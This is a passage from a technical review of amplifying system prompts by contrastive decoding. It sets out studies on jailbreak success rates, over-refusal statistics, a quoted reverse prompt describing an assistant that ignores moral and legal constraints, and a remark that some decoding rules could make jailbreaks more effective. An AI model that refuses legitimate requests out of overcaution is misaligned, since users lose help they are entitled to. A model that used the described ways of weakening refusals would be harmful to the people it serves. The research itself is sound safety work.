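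But length alone does not seem to remove the benefit. Mu and colleagues found their largest gain on long conversations full of distractors. Kim and colleagues report a more direct comparison for OPAD, a related decoding method that also uses the difference between predictions with and without an instruction. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, OPAD raised accuracy in multi-turn conversations from 23.7% to 34.4% when the user's instructions agreed with the system prompt, but accuracy fell from 6.5% to 6.1% when they conflicted. In single-turn tests with conflicting instructions, OPAD raised accuracy from 12.2% to 15.9%. Conflict that builds up over several turns may therefore be a bigger obstacle than length.

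### Increasing attention instead

Split-softmax strengthens the instruction inside the model, without a reference prompt or a second pass. If a share π of the attention goes to the system prompt, the method increases it to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the total remains one. A smaller k has a stronger effect. With k = 0.5, the system prompt's share rises from 4% to 20%, and the share for the rest of the conversation falls from 96% to 80%.

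Split-softmax increases the system prompt's influence on the model's internal calculations, while amplification exaggerates the prompt's effect on the output without changing those calculations. In principle, split-softmax could therefore help in a long conversation where the instruction has almost stopped affecting the output.

Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax, including versions that changed only some of the middle layers, and saw little improvement from any of them, though they give no figures. Their benchmarks include many short exchanges, where attention to the system prompt has little time to fade, and they used newer models than Li and colleagues did. Either difference could explain the result, but the evidence for split-softmax comes mainly from the team that invented it.

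*The Safety Operator* (2026) describes two other methods that increase attention to instructions. PASTA multiplies the attention to marked passages in selected parts of the model, and InstABoost adds a constant to the attention scores before they become shares. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that boosting attention could improve instruction following, but warns that some earlier methods of this kind can make the model focus too much on the instruction, so acting on attention does not remove the risk of over-amplifying.

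### Which models these results cover

These studies tested amplification on GPT4All-J and Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (2024), and Olmo 3.1 (late 2025). Kim and colleagues also ran their full method on Qwen3-14B (2025). All are open models, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. A brief search found no tests on models released in 2026.

Two results suggest that newer models will gain less from amplification. Amplification added little after Mu and colleagues trained Llama to follow system prompts, and developers now commonly include such training. Olmo 3.1, the newest model tested, gained 2.5 points on IFEval at γ = 2 and lost 5.0 at γ = 3. Neither result is conclusive, because a newer model may still ignore instructions that conflict with its training, and amplification has had some of its largest effects on such instructions.

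## Does amplification make a model safer or only readier to refuse?

A model given a safety instruction should refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. It can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one (over-refusal). A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so fewer harmful answers don't necessarily mean a better model. Amplification has sharply reduced harmful answers from models with weak safety training. In studies that also counted refusals of legitimate requests, amplification mostly made models more likely to refuse in general.

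### How safety methods form the contrast

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) introduced reverse prompt contrastive decoding, which amplifies a safety prompt by contrasting it with its opposite. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reused a reverse prompt from that paper, which describes a dishonest assistant that must always answer, "ignoring religious, moral, and legal constraints".

*SafeDecoding* (2024) contrasts models instead of prompts, shifting the model's probabilities towards those of an "expert" model with extra safety training. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), it does this only for the first few tokens, making the opening words of a refusal more likely and those of a compliant answer less likely.

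Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, argue that handwritten prompts limit the contrast. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, uses an optimiser to find two soft prompts, which are sequences of numerical vectors that the model receives in place of words. ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, and a Llama 2 model without safety training answered each one under three prompts. The optimiser then adjusted one soft prompt to make refusals of the unsafe requests more likely, and the other to make compliance more likely. It also trained both to keep answers to the safe requests likely, to guard against over-refusal. The optimisation takes a few minutes of GPU time per model.

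*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) returns to handwritten pairs and adds the plausibility threshold. It applies the same procedure to other goals, such as honesty, by changing the pair.

Zhang, Bi, Hu and their colleagues all subtract a multiple, α, of the reference logits from the instructed logits. This is equivalent to amplification at γ = 1/(1 − α) with the temperature also multiplied by γ. An α of 0.5 corresponds to γ = 2, and γ grows without limit as α approaches 1. The higher temperature makes sampling more random but doesn't affect a decoder that always takes the most likely token.

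### Fewer harmful answers, mostly from weak models

One comparison in *SafeDecoding* covers four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Against Vicuna, an early open chatbot, the attacks succeeded 88% to 100% of the time under ordinary decoding and at most 4% of the time with the paper's method. Against Llama 2, the method reduced the success rates from a range of 2% to 32% to at most 4%.

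Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, most from 2023 or earlier, on five sets of 100 harmful requests. With a handwritten safety prompt and ordinary decoding, 71.4% of the answers were harmless. Amplifying that prompt against no system prompt raised the figure to 85.4%, and amplifying it against a handwritten opposite, as *ROSE Doesn't Do That* proposed, raised it to 84.4%. The optimised pair of prompts reached 92.4%. Part of this last gain comes from a better safety prompt, because the optimised one also outperformed the handwritten one under ordinary decoding.

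The gains depended heavily on the model. The share of harmless answers rose from 50.4% to 92.2% for the Llama 2 model without safety training, but only from 92.4% to 97.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Two models with thorough safety training, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already gave harmless answers at least 98% of the time on the three sets tried, so they had almost no room to improve.

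Bi and colleagues used harder requests. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, places harmful questions inside adversarial prompts. A trained classifier labels each of the 1,350 answers as safe or unsafe. The fluency score is based on short word sequences, and higher is better.

| Model | Safe answers (%), original | With PromptCD | Fluency, original | With PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40.6 | 96.7 | 7.01 | 7.29 |
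| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.2 | 95.3 | 7.46 | 5.95 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.9 | 38.7 | 7.66 | 7.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 76.0 | 8.01 | 6.44 |

These gains seem to combine the effects of adding a safety prompt and amplifying it, because the comparison is with the original model, not with the same prompt under ordinary decoding. On SafeEdit's four other tests, Llama 2 answered safely 41% of the time on average originally, 83% at γ = 1.25, 90% at γ = 2 and 85% at γ = 5. Most of the gain appeared with only slight amplification, so much of it may be due to the prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues also found that safety peaked at a moderate strength and then declined, and they recommend the equivalent of γ = 1.7 to 2.

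None of these figures measures how often the models refused legitimate requests. Zhang and colleagues tested general ability on three weakly aligned models, using 100 everyday instructions. A judge compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the share it preferred fell by two percentage points on average and by seven on one model. But over-refusal mainly affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and everyday instructions may include few of those. Bi and colleagues report better "helpfulness", but they measured whether answers followed a supplied document, and they used a different pair of prompts for that test.

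### Counting both kinds of failure

Dong and colleagues' off-topic experiment measured both failures, although its rule concerned scope, not harm. The system prompt restricted an assistant to one field, such as medicine, and the assistant had to answer questions within that field and refuse all others. The test covered 21 fields, with 50 in-field and 50 off-topic questions for each, and used the default assistant prompt as the reference.

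| Model | On-topic questions answered (%), γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Off-topic questions refused (%), γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53 | 36 | 25 | 66 | 76 | 86 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89 | 84 | 75 | 33 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90 | 80 | 73 | 52 | 61 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 73 | 44 | 18 | 61 | 81 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80 | 66 | 61 | 50 | 76 | 77 |

At γ = 3, Llama refused most off-topic questions, but it also refused more than half of the on-topic ones. Dong and colleagues' table shows acceptance of on-topic questions falling at every step on all five models, although they write at one point that it "remains stable or even increases". They later acknowledge that this form of the method often achieves safety by over-refusing. Their combined score also understates the loss. For Llama, it fell only from 50 at γ = 2 to 49 at γ = 3, while acceptance fell by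 29 points.

The odds of refusal roughly indicate whether the models got better at telling on-topic questions from off-topic ones. If amplification only made a model readier to refuse, its odds of refusing would grow by about the same factor for both. Four of the five models come close to this pattern, if every unanswered on-topic question counts as a refusal. From γ = 1 to γ = 3, their odds grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 for on-topic questions and 2.9 to 3.4 for off-topic ones. Llama did worse, with odds that grew about 19-fold for off-topic questions and over 100-fold for on-topic ones, though the larger figure is imprecise because it starts from only about a dozen refusals.

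Replacing the default reference with an opposite prompt, which described an overly helpful assistant, gave a much better balance. At γ = 4, Llama refused 63% of off-topic questions and answered 96% of on-topic ones. With the default reference, it answered only 73% of on-topic questions at a similar refusal rate of 61%.

The opposite prompt did not help the models refuse off-topic questions reworded to trick the assistant into answering. Llama refused fewer than 5% of these at every strength, compared with 30% at γ = 3 under the default reference. Qwen-2.5-14B refused 45% without amplification and 35% with it. Refusals fell on four of the five models, although Dong and colleagues present handling such questions as a particular strength of this version. This is probably because the opposite prompt makes amplification favour answering anything that looks on-topic, including a reworded off-topic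 question. On Qwen-2.5-14B, acceptance of genuine on-topic questions rose from 89% to 94%.

### Why one fixed push cannot fix both

If a safety prompt makes a model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, amplifying it reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal, and weakening it does the reverse. Suppose that, with the prompt, a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and a similar-looking harmless one 20% of the time, and that the prompt has doubled the odds of refusal in both cases. Amplifying the prompt to γ = 3 multiplies the odds by another four, so the model refuses 94% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. Removing the prompt's effect entirely, at γ = 0, lowers these rates to 67% and 11%.

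A single amplification strength could reduce both harmful compliance and needless refusals only if the instruction made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Dong and colleagues' opposite prompt came close to this for plainly worded questions, but safety prompts often don't separate the two kinds of request so well. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to safety training, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with cues in those requests, including some that are harmless.

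In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3-8B refusing to answer "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game, and explaining that killing is illegal. System prompts that put safety before helpfulness made such refusals more common.

Qi and colleagues tested the effects of steering Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B toward or away from refusal. They obtained a "refusal distribution" by contrasting each model's predictions under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" with its predictions under no system prompt. They compared adding this distribution on every request, subtracting it on every request, and choosing between the two for each request. The table averages the three models' results over three sets of harmless but suspicious-looking requests and three sets of harmful ones.

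| Decoding | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5 | 99.5 |
| Always adding | 48.0 | 99.9 |
| Always subtracting | 14.8 | 97.5 |
| Choosing per request | 19.2 | 99.6 |

Always adding barely improved safety here, because the models already refused nearly every harmful request, and it raised over-refusal by more than half. Always subtracting halved over-refusal but let more harmful requests through. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* notes that when an attacker can keep trying, the risk is that any one of many answers fails to refuse. A drop in the refusal rate from 99.5% to 97.5% then matters. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 39% at a 99.5% refusal rate and 92% at 97.5%. Because the operation is reversible, amplification protects only where the operator controls the decoding.

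### Choosing the direction for each request

Qi and colleagues' method, adaptive contrastive decoding, decides whether to add or subtract the refusal distribution by checking whether the model would refuse anyway. At each step, it finds the most likely token under the refusal prompt. If that token is also the most likely without the prompt, and the model is nearly as confident in it, the method adds the refusal distribution. Otherwise, it subtracts the distribution. Because the method adds or subtracts probabilities rather than logits, its strength can't be converted to a value of γ.

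In the Call of Duty example, Qwen3-8B gave "I", the first word of its refusal, a probability of 60.8%. It gave "Kill" and "Sure", the openings of a helpful answer, 0.87% and 0.41%. Subtracting the refusal distribution raised "Kill" to 90%. This works only with a loose plausibility threshold. The usual threshold, one tenth of the top word's probability, would have been about 6% and excluded both helpful openings, so Qi and colleagues used one hundredth instead.

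Removing the threshold made the output unreliable. When asked about good ways of killing time at the airport, one model replied "Airort delays K". Llama 3's refusal rate then appeared to rise to 58% for harmless requests and fall to 86% for harmful ones, but Qi and colleagues warn against trusting scores for such broken text.

With the threshold, over-refusal fell from 33% to 17% on Llama 3, from 41% to 33% on Gemma 2 and from 15% to 8% on Qwen3. GPT-4 rated the models' general answers about the same, at an average of 4.49 out of 5 compared with 4.43. An earlier method that always subtracts scored 3.88.

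The program adjusted only the first ten tokens, so it increased generation time by only 2% to 5%. Extending the adjustment to the whole answer changed over-refusal by about one point or less on each model. This supports the earlier prediction, based on diffusion models, that amplification affects refusals mainly through their first few words.

The results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the models already refused almost all of the harmful requests under ordinary decoding. The rule itself suggests that the method could make some jailbreaks more effective. If a disguised request leads the model to begin with "Sure", the two predictions disagree, and the program subtracts the refusal distribution, which pushes the model further towards complying. So the method can undo an unnecessary refusal, but it can't reliably correct a harmful answer the model was already inclined to give.

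A separate judge can avoid this problem in models that also take images, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The right response from these models can depend on the picture. "How do I run faster?" is harmless if the picture shows a park, but not if it shows someone at the edge of a cliff.

The method first contrasts the model's predictions from the real image with those from a noisy copy, which amplifies the effect of the image rather than an instruction. Another model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then judges from the request and the image whether answering would be safe. For roughly the first five tokens, the method raises the logits of typical refusal words if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe".

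The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-32B. Accuracy is the average over safe and unsafe situations, so a model that always answered would score 50%. The refusals come from a separate set of harmless requests.

| Decoding | Accuracy (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.4 | 23.7 |
| Image contrast only | 56.9 | 6.7 |
| Judge only | 57.6 | 10.7 |
| Both, with GPT-4o as judge | 65.0 | 6.3 |
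| Both, with the model as its own judge | 63.0 | 7.7 |
| Both, with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 55.9 | 14.8 |

Both failures became less common, which no fixed push had achieved in Qi and colleagues' tests. With a defensive prompt that always warned it about risks, the model caught 55% of the unsafe situations in conversation but refused 37% of the harmless requests. GPT-4o alone scored 53.3% and refused 22.7%, so the improvement doesn't simply come from using a stronger model's judgment. Even the best version recognised only a little over a third of the unsafe situations, up from about 12%. The method also needs an extra model, and total running time rose by 15% to 24%.

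### Intervening only after a draft goes wrong

Hu and colleagues tested intervening only once a model starts to write something harmful. They first measured the effect of keeping contrastive decoding always on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a safety prompt and subtracted the logits of an uncensored version of the same model given the reverse prompt. As α rose from 0 to 1, harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 6.6%. But on requests that the model had already handled safely, its win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o itself, fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

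The loss of quality is unsurprising at α = 1, where the rule ranks tokens only by the difference between the two models and has no plausibility threshold to remove junk tokens. Broken text may account for some of the apparent gain in safety, because the classifier counts an answer as harmful only if the harm is unambiguous.

CARE, the method Hu and colleagues propose, holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, checks the text. If the guard model classifies the text as harmful, CARE deletes those tokens and generates them again with an intervention, up to five times. The intervention can be contrastive decoding or what they call introspection, in which the model criticises its own draft, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there.

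| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Wins against GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding always on, α = 1 | 6.55 | about 0 |
| Rollback, ordinary resampling | 10.06 | 58.3 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding at α = 0.5 (γ = 2) | 9.17 | 57.7 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding at α = 1 | 4.57 | 49.6 |
| Rollback, introspection | 4.53 | 56.0 |

Using contrastive decoding only on flagged passages preserved most of the quality, but moderate contrast added little. The equivalent of γ = 2 prevented less than one more harmful answer in a hundred than ordinary resampling did. Much stronger contrast reduced harm, but introspection reduced it as much with a smaller loss of quality and without a second set of logits.

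The comparison favours rollback, because the same classifier triggered the interventions and scored the final answers. Rollback also doesn't reduce existing over-refusal, since the guard model checks for harmful text, not unnecessary refusals. As the hidden passage grew longer, the system became safer but quality gradually declined. About 1% of answers were harmful when users waited for an average of 120 tokens. The program never intervenes if a jailbreak also gets past the guard model, and it lets the answer continue if every rewrite fails.

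## Does amplification harm reasoning and knowledge?

Amplification changes the probabilities of every token in an answer, so it can also affect tasks unrelated to the instruction, such as solving a mathematics problem or recalling a date. At about γ = 1.5, benchmark averages usually rise or fall by a few points, and models that already do well seem more likely to get worse. At γ = 3, all five models that Dong and colleagues tested became worse at mathematics. The little direct evidence about safety instructions covers knowledge, not reasoning.

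### Early results

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues ran three families of models on nine standard benchmarks at γ = 1 and γ = 1.5. They amplified the whole prompt, including the question, against a reference that kept only the prompt's last token. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

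Amplification lowered accuracy on TriviaQA for all four sizes of LLaMA, by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and for the three largest Pythia models. These were the only models that answered more than 20% of the questions correctly without amplification. None of the weaker models lost accuracy, and most gained slightly. Amplifying the question may keep a weak model on the subject but do little for a model that already stays on it.

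Sanchez and colleagues also had two chatbots reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mild amplification raised both accuracy and the share of answers that ended in a form the scoring program could read. At high strengths, the program could still read the answers, but accuracy fell.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall when they contrasted two models instead of two prompts. They subtracted the predictions of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from those of LLaMA models of several sizes. Their strength parameter β equals γ − 1. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

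| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

The largest model gained almost seven points at γ = 1.25 and lost more than six at γ = 2. O'Brien and Lewis used a plausibility threshold of one tenth throughout, so implausible tokens probably don't explain the loss. A solution can also fail because the model chooses the wrong one of several plausible tokens.

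Factual recall worsened even at γ = 1.5, where reasoning improved. LLaMA-65B fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. O'Brien and Lewis also read solutions to 100 GSM8K problems. With contrast, arithmetic errors rose from four to eight, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they fit their explanation that the method amplifies whatever the large model has learned better than the small one, which would favour planning a solution over simple arithmetic.

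One of their experiments is closer to instruction amplification. They contrasted LLaMA-65B with the same model prompted with incorrect worked examples, which raised its GSM8K score only from 51.0% to 52.0%. The model still solved 41.3% of the problems when given only the incorrect examples, so it may have been too accurate to provide a useful contrast. The larger gains from contrasting two models may therefore not carry over to contrasting two prompts.

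### Amplifying every token or only the uncertain ones

In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary decoding with two kinds of amplification at γ = 1.5 on five newer models. Uniform amplification changes the prediction at every token, while their selective method changes it only where the model is uncertain.

The selective method measures uncertainty by entropy. At each step, the program multiplies each token's probability by its logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.5 when two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, 0.7 when two tokens are equally likely, and 1.6 when five are. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the program amplifies the instruction. Otherwise, it picks a token as usual.

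Yang and colleagues also avoid the second cache that amplification normally needs. At an uncertain position, the program temporarily adds "OUTPUT ERROR" after the prompt and the text written so far, then uses the model's next prediction as the reference. Everything before the added phrase is already in the main cache, so the program processes only two extra tokens.

The table shows each model's average of seven scores from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The selective results use an entropy threshold of 0.5.

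| Model | Ordinary decoding | Uniform amplification | Selective amplification | Tokens amplified selectively (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 22 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31 |

Uniform amplification raised all seven scores of DeepSeek-R1-7B, the weakest model, and lowered all seven of Qwen3-32B, the strongest. The other three models' average scores each changed by less than a point. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, every model except DeepSeek lost between 0.3 and 1.8 points. Selective amplification raised the average scores of all five models.

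These averages don't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of tokens, because the two methods also seem to use different references. Yang and colleagues describe uniform amplification as using a reference in which "OUTPUT ERROR" replaces the question. The selective method's reference keeps the question and adds that phrase at the end.

A smaller test on Qwen3-8B better isolates the effect of token choice. Yang and colleagues applied the selective method to either the confident tokens or the uncertain ones, dividing them at an entropy of 1.5. The model answered each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, eight times with random sampling.

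| Tokens amplified | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8 |
| All, by the uniform method | 73.3 |
| Confident tokens only | 71.7 |
| Uncertain tokens only | 78.3 |

Amplifying only the uncertain tokens, about 2% of the text, produced 11 more correct answers out of 240 than ordinary decoding, and amplifying only the confident tokens produced five fewer. Yang and colleagues call the second result a significant degradation, but a difference of five answers could easily be chance. The threshold of 1.5 was also the best of five they tried on this model, and the thresholds on either side of it, 1 and 2, gave about 75%. With the highest threshold, the program amplified only one token in 10,000 for Ling-mini-2.0, yet the model's score rose by five points, so chance differences on this test may be large.

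The losses from uniform amplification on AIME are clearer for Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 79.6% to 72.9%. With selective amplification at a threshold of 0.5, the model scored 84.6%.

Amplifying confident tokens could do harm even though it rarely changes the top choice. Yang and colleagues found that uniform amplification changed the top choice mostly at uncertain tokens. But a long solution contains thousands of confident tokens. If amplification turned one in 5,000 into a mistake, a solution with 10,000 confident tokens would contain two such mistakes on average, and later steps might build on them.

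In one published example, Qwen3-8B under uniform amplification repeatedly made a claim and then withdrew it. On a group of five benchmarks, uniform amplification took 2.7 times as long as ordinary decoding for Qwen3-14B. A second pass per token should only about double the time, and the remaining increase is consistent with the model writing some extra text of this kind. Selective amplification at a threshold of 0.5 took 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding.

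### What the selective gains depend on

In the selective method, both predictions include the whole prompt and the contrast comes from the phrase "OUTPUT ERROR", so the method doesn't amplify an instruction in the usual sense. A safety instruction would create a different contrast, and it may matter at different positions from those where the model is uncertain about a calculation.

It is also unclear why the phrase works. Yang and colleagues found that "OUTPUT CORRECT" and even the word "apple" improved on ordinary decoding, though by less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did, and they don't explain why. Perhaps any inserted phrase interrupts the sentence, which would make the reference favour words that can follow almost anything. Amplification would then make those generic words less likely.

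Some of the improvement comes from avoiding repetition. For the seven-score averages, the decoder always chose the most likely token, which can trap a model in a loop. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-7B repeated itself heavily and scored 29.3%. Selective amplification raised the score to 51.5%, and this increase accounts for about a third of the model's average gain. Random sampling might have broken many of these loops without amplification.

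The AIME test did use random sampling. On that test, the same threshold of 0.5 lowered DeepSeek's score from 54.2% to 51.7%, while a threshold of 1 raised it to 62.9%. A developer would therefore have to choose the threshold on separate test problems, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

### Telling a model to do well

Dong and colleagues amplified an actual system prompt and measured math performance in the same test. They asked models to pose as strong students as well as weak ones, because a lower score under the strong-student prompt could not be explained as following the instruction. As in their other tests, they set no plausibility threshold. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under the strong-student prompt.

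| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

At γ = 2, only Llama-3.1-8B changed by more than 2.5 points. At γ = 3, all five models did worse than without amplification, by an average of 12.5 points. Llama, which had gained the most from amplification on IFEval, lost the most. Dong and colleagues describe the loss as a possible "steering tax" on general abilities.

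Amplifying an instruction can harm reasoning if the instruction slightly distracts the model from its task. Suppose a model gives the right digit in a calculation a probability of 99% under the reference prompt and 95% under the instruction, with the rest going to one wrong digit. Ordinary decoding would rarely go wrong. But amplification magnifies the four-point drop along with the instruction's intended effects. The right digit's probability falls to 89% at γ = 1.5, 78% at γ = 2 and 41% at γ = 3.

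A plausibility threshold of one tenth would exclude the wrong digit in this example. But if the instruction had lowered the right digit's probability to 90%, the wrong digit, at 10%, would pass. An entropy threshold of 0.5 would leave the prediction unchanged in both cases. No published work has tested either remedy on this task, so it is unclear how much of the 12.5 points they could recover.

### Which mistakes contrast can correct

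Average scores combine the wrong answers that amplification corrects with the right answers that it spoils. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately for three models that answer questions about recordings, such as a speaker's emotion or the source of a sound. Their two most effective methods amplified the recording's effect at γ = 2, using either no recording or a noisy copy as the reference.

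GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers into four types. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the model with the most varied errors, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human annotators' labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The table shows how often contrast corrected each type of error in that model, averaged over the two methods.

| Type of wrong answer | Corrected by contrast (%) |
|---|---|
| The model claims that there is no recording | 41.2 |
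| The model guesses or declines to answer | 34.2 |
| The model gives specific but faulty reasoning | 22.8 |
| The model asserts a wrong answer without evidence | 19.1 |

Contrast worked best when the model had failed to use the recording, and less well when it had used it but reasoned badly. The first word of the answer helps explain the difference. Without a recording, Qwen2.5-Omni tended to start with "Hmm" or "Sorry", so subtracting its predictions without the recording made such openings less likely. When this changed the first word of a "no recording" answer, the final answer became correct 56% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the first word stayed the same. For answers with faulty reasoning, the rate was about 23% whether or not the first word changed.

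DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 made few errors of the kinds that contrast corrects well. Faulty reasoning accounted for 80.5% of DeSTA2.5-Audio's errors, and unsupported assertions accounted for 99.5% of Audio Flamingo 3's. Their scores changed little, and some fell. By comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one set of listening tests rose from 69.6% to 82.7% with the better method.

Between 91% and 94% of the answers that were right without contrast stayed right with it. If a model is already accurate, losing even a small share of its right answers can outweigh the corrections. Audio Flamingo 3 kept 93.8% of its right answers and corrected 17.6% of its main type of error. If those rates held at every level of accuracy, contrast would help a model that started below about 74% accuracy and harm one that started above it. The same arithmetic may partly explain why uniform amplification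 helped DeepSeek-R1-7B but harmed Qwen3-32B, though Lin and colleagues studied audio, not mathematics.

Lin and colleagues also adapted Yang and colleagues' selective method, using "Ignore Audio" as the negative prompt and an entropy threshold of 1. Qwen2.5-Omni's average on the listening tests rose to 76.6%, but its accuracy on MMAR, a harder test of reasoning about sound, fell from 45.1% to 39.8%. Audio Flamingo 3 lost one to three points on each of the three benchmarks. They used a strength of γ = 2 instead of 1.5, so this isn't an exact replication, but the results suggest that amplifying only uncertain tokens can still reduce accuracy.

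### What happens with safety prompts

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) reported that contrasting a safety prompt with its opposite left MMLU scores about the same and improved answers to general requests. Its experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, and found larger losses. It also tested ordinary decoding with a safety prompt written for Llama 2, which helps separate the effect of a safety prompt from that of the contrast.

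| Model | MMLU (%), no safety prompt | Safety prompt only | Reverse-prompt contrast | Harmful requests refused (%), no safety prompt | Safety prompt only | Reverse-prompt contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55.6 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 | 28.4 | 28.5 | 90.5 | 97.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.8 | 55.7 | 48.8 | 88.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 |

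Llama-3.1-8B lost 17 points on MMLU with the contrast, but it lost just as much with the safety prompt alone. Mistral showed the same pattern with smaller losses. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did clearly worse with the contrast than with the safety prompt alone, by about seven points. The comparison is inexact because the contrast used the safety prompt supplied with the original method, not the one for Llama 2.

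The contrast also made both Llama 3.1 models refuse fewer harmful requests than they did with no safety prompt, whereas the safety prompt alone raised refusals to 97.5%. Si and colleagues suspect that the reverse prompt does not reliably make Llama 3 models produce unsafe answers. If a model still refuses under the reverse prompt, subtracting that prediction makes refusals less likely. For example, if the model would refuse 90% of the time under the safety prompt and 95% under the reverse prompt, amplification at γ = 2 would lower refusals to 81%.

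Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so they would have missed any worded differently. On MMLU, they gave the models no worked examples, and Llama-2-7B scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the losses may come from trouble with the answer format rather than missing knowledge. Li and colleagues had also seen MMLU scores fall as they strengthened amplification in long conversations, but their system prompts were not mainly about safety.

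No published study appears to have amplified a safety instruction and measured step-by-step reasoning in the same run. MMLU scores cannot replace that measurement, because MMLU questions need only a short answer, while a mathematics solution can take thousands of tokens and a single wrong one can ruin it.

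## Does amplification make outputs more alike?

Amplification usually makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. The direct measurements come mainly from a small coding model and a model that writes music, and apparently no one has published a test of a chatbot with an amplified safety instruction. The effect depends on the instruction, because amplifying a request to be original can increase variety.

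### What counts as variety

Variety can mean the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, the differences among several answers to one prompt, or the differences among answers to many prompts.

Entropy measures the spread of next-token probabilities, but it is a poor guide to how much whole answers differ. Suppose a model writes 500-token stories. If the first token determines which of eight plots the story follows, and the model has only one way to continue each plot, the average entropy per token is close to zero even though the model can write eight different stories. If the model always tells the same plot but chooses between synonyms at every other word, entropy is much higher, but the stories are the same in substance.

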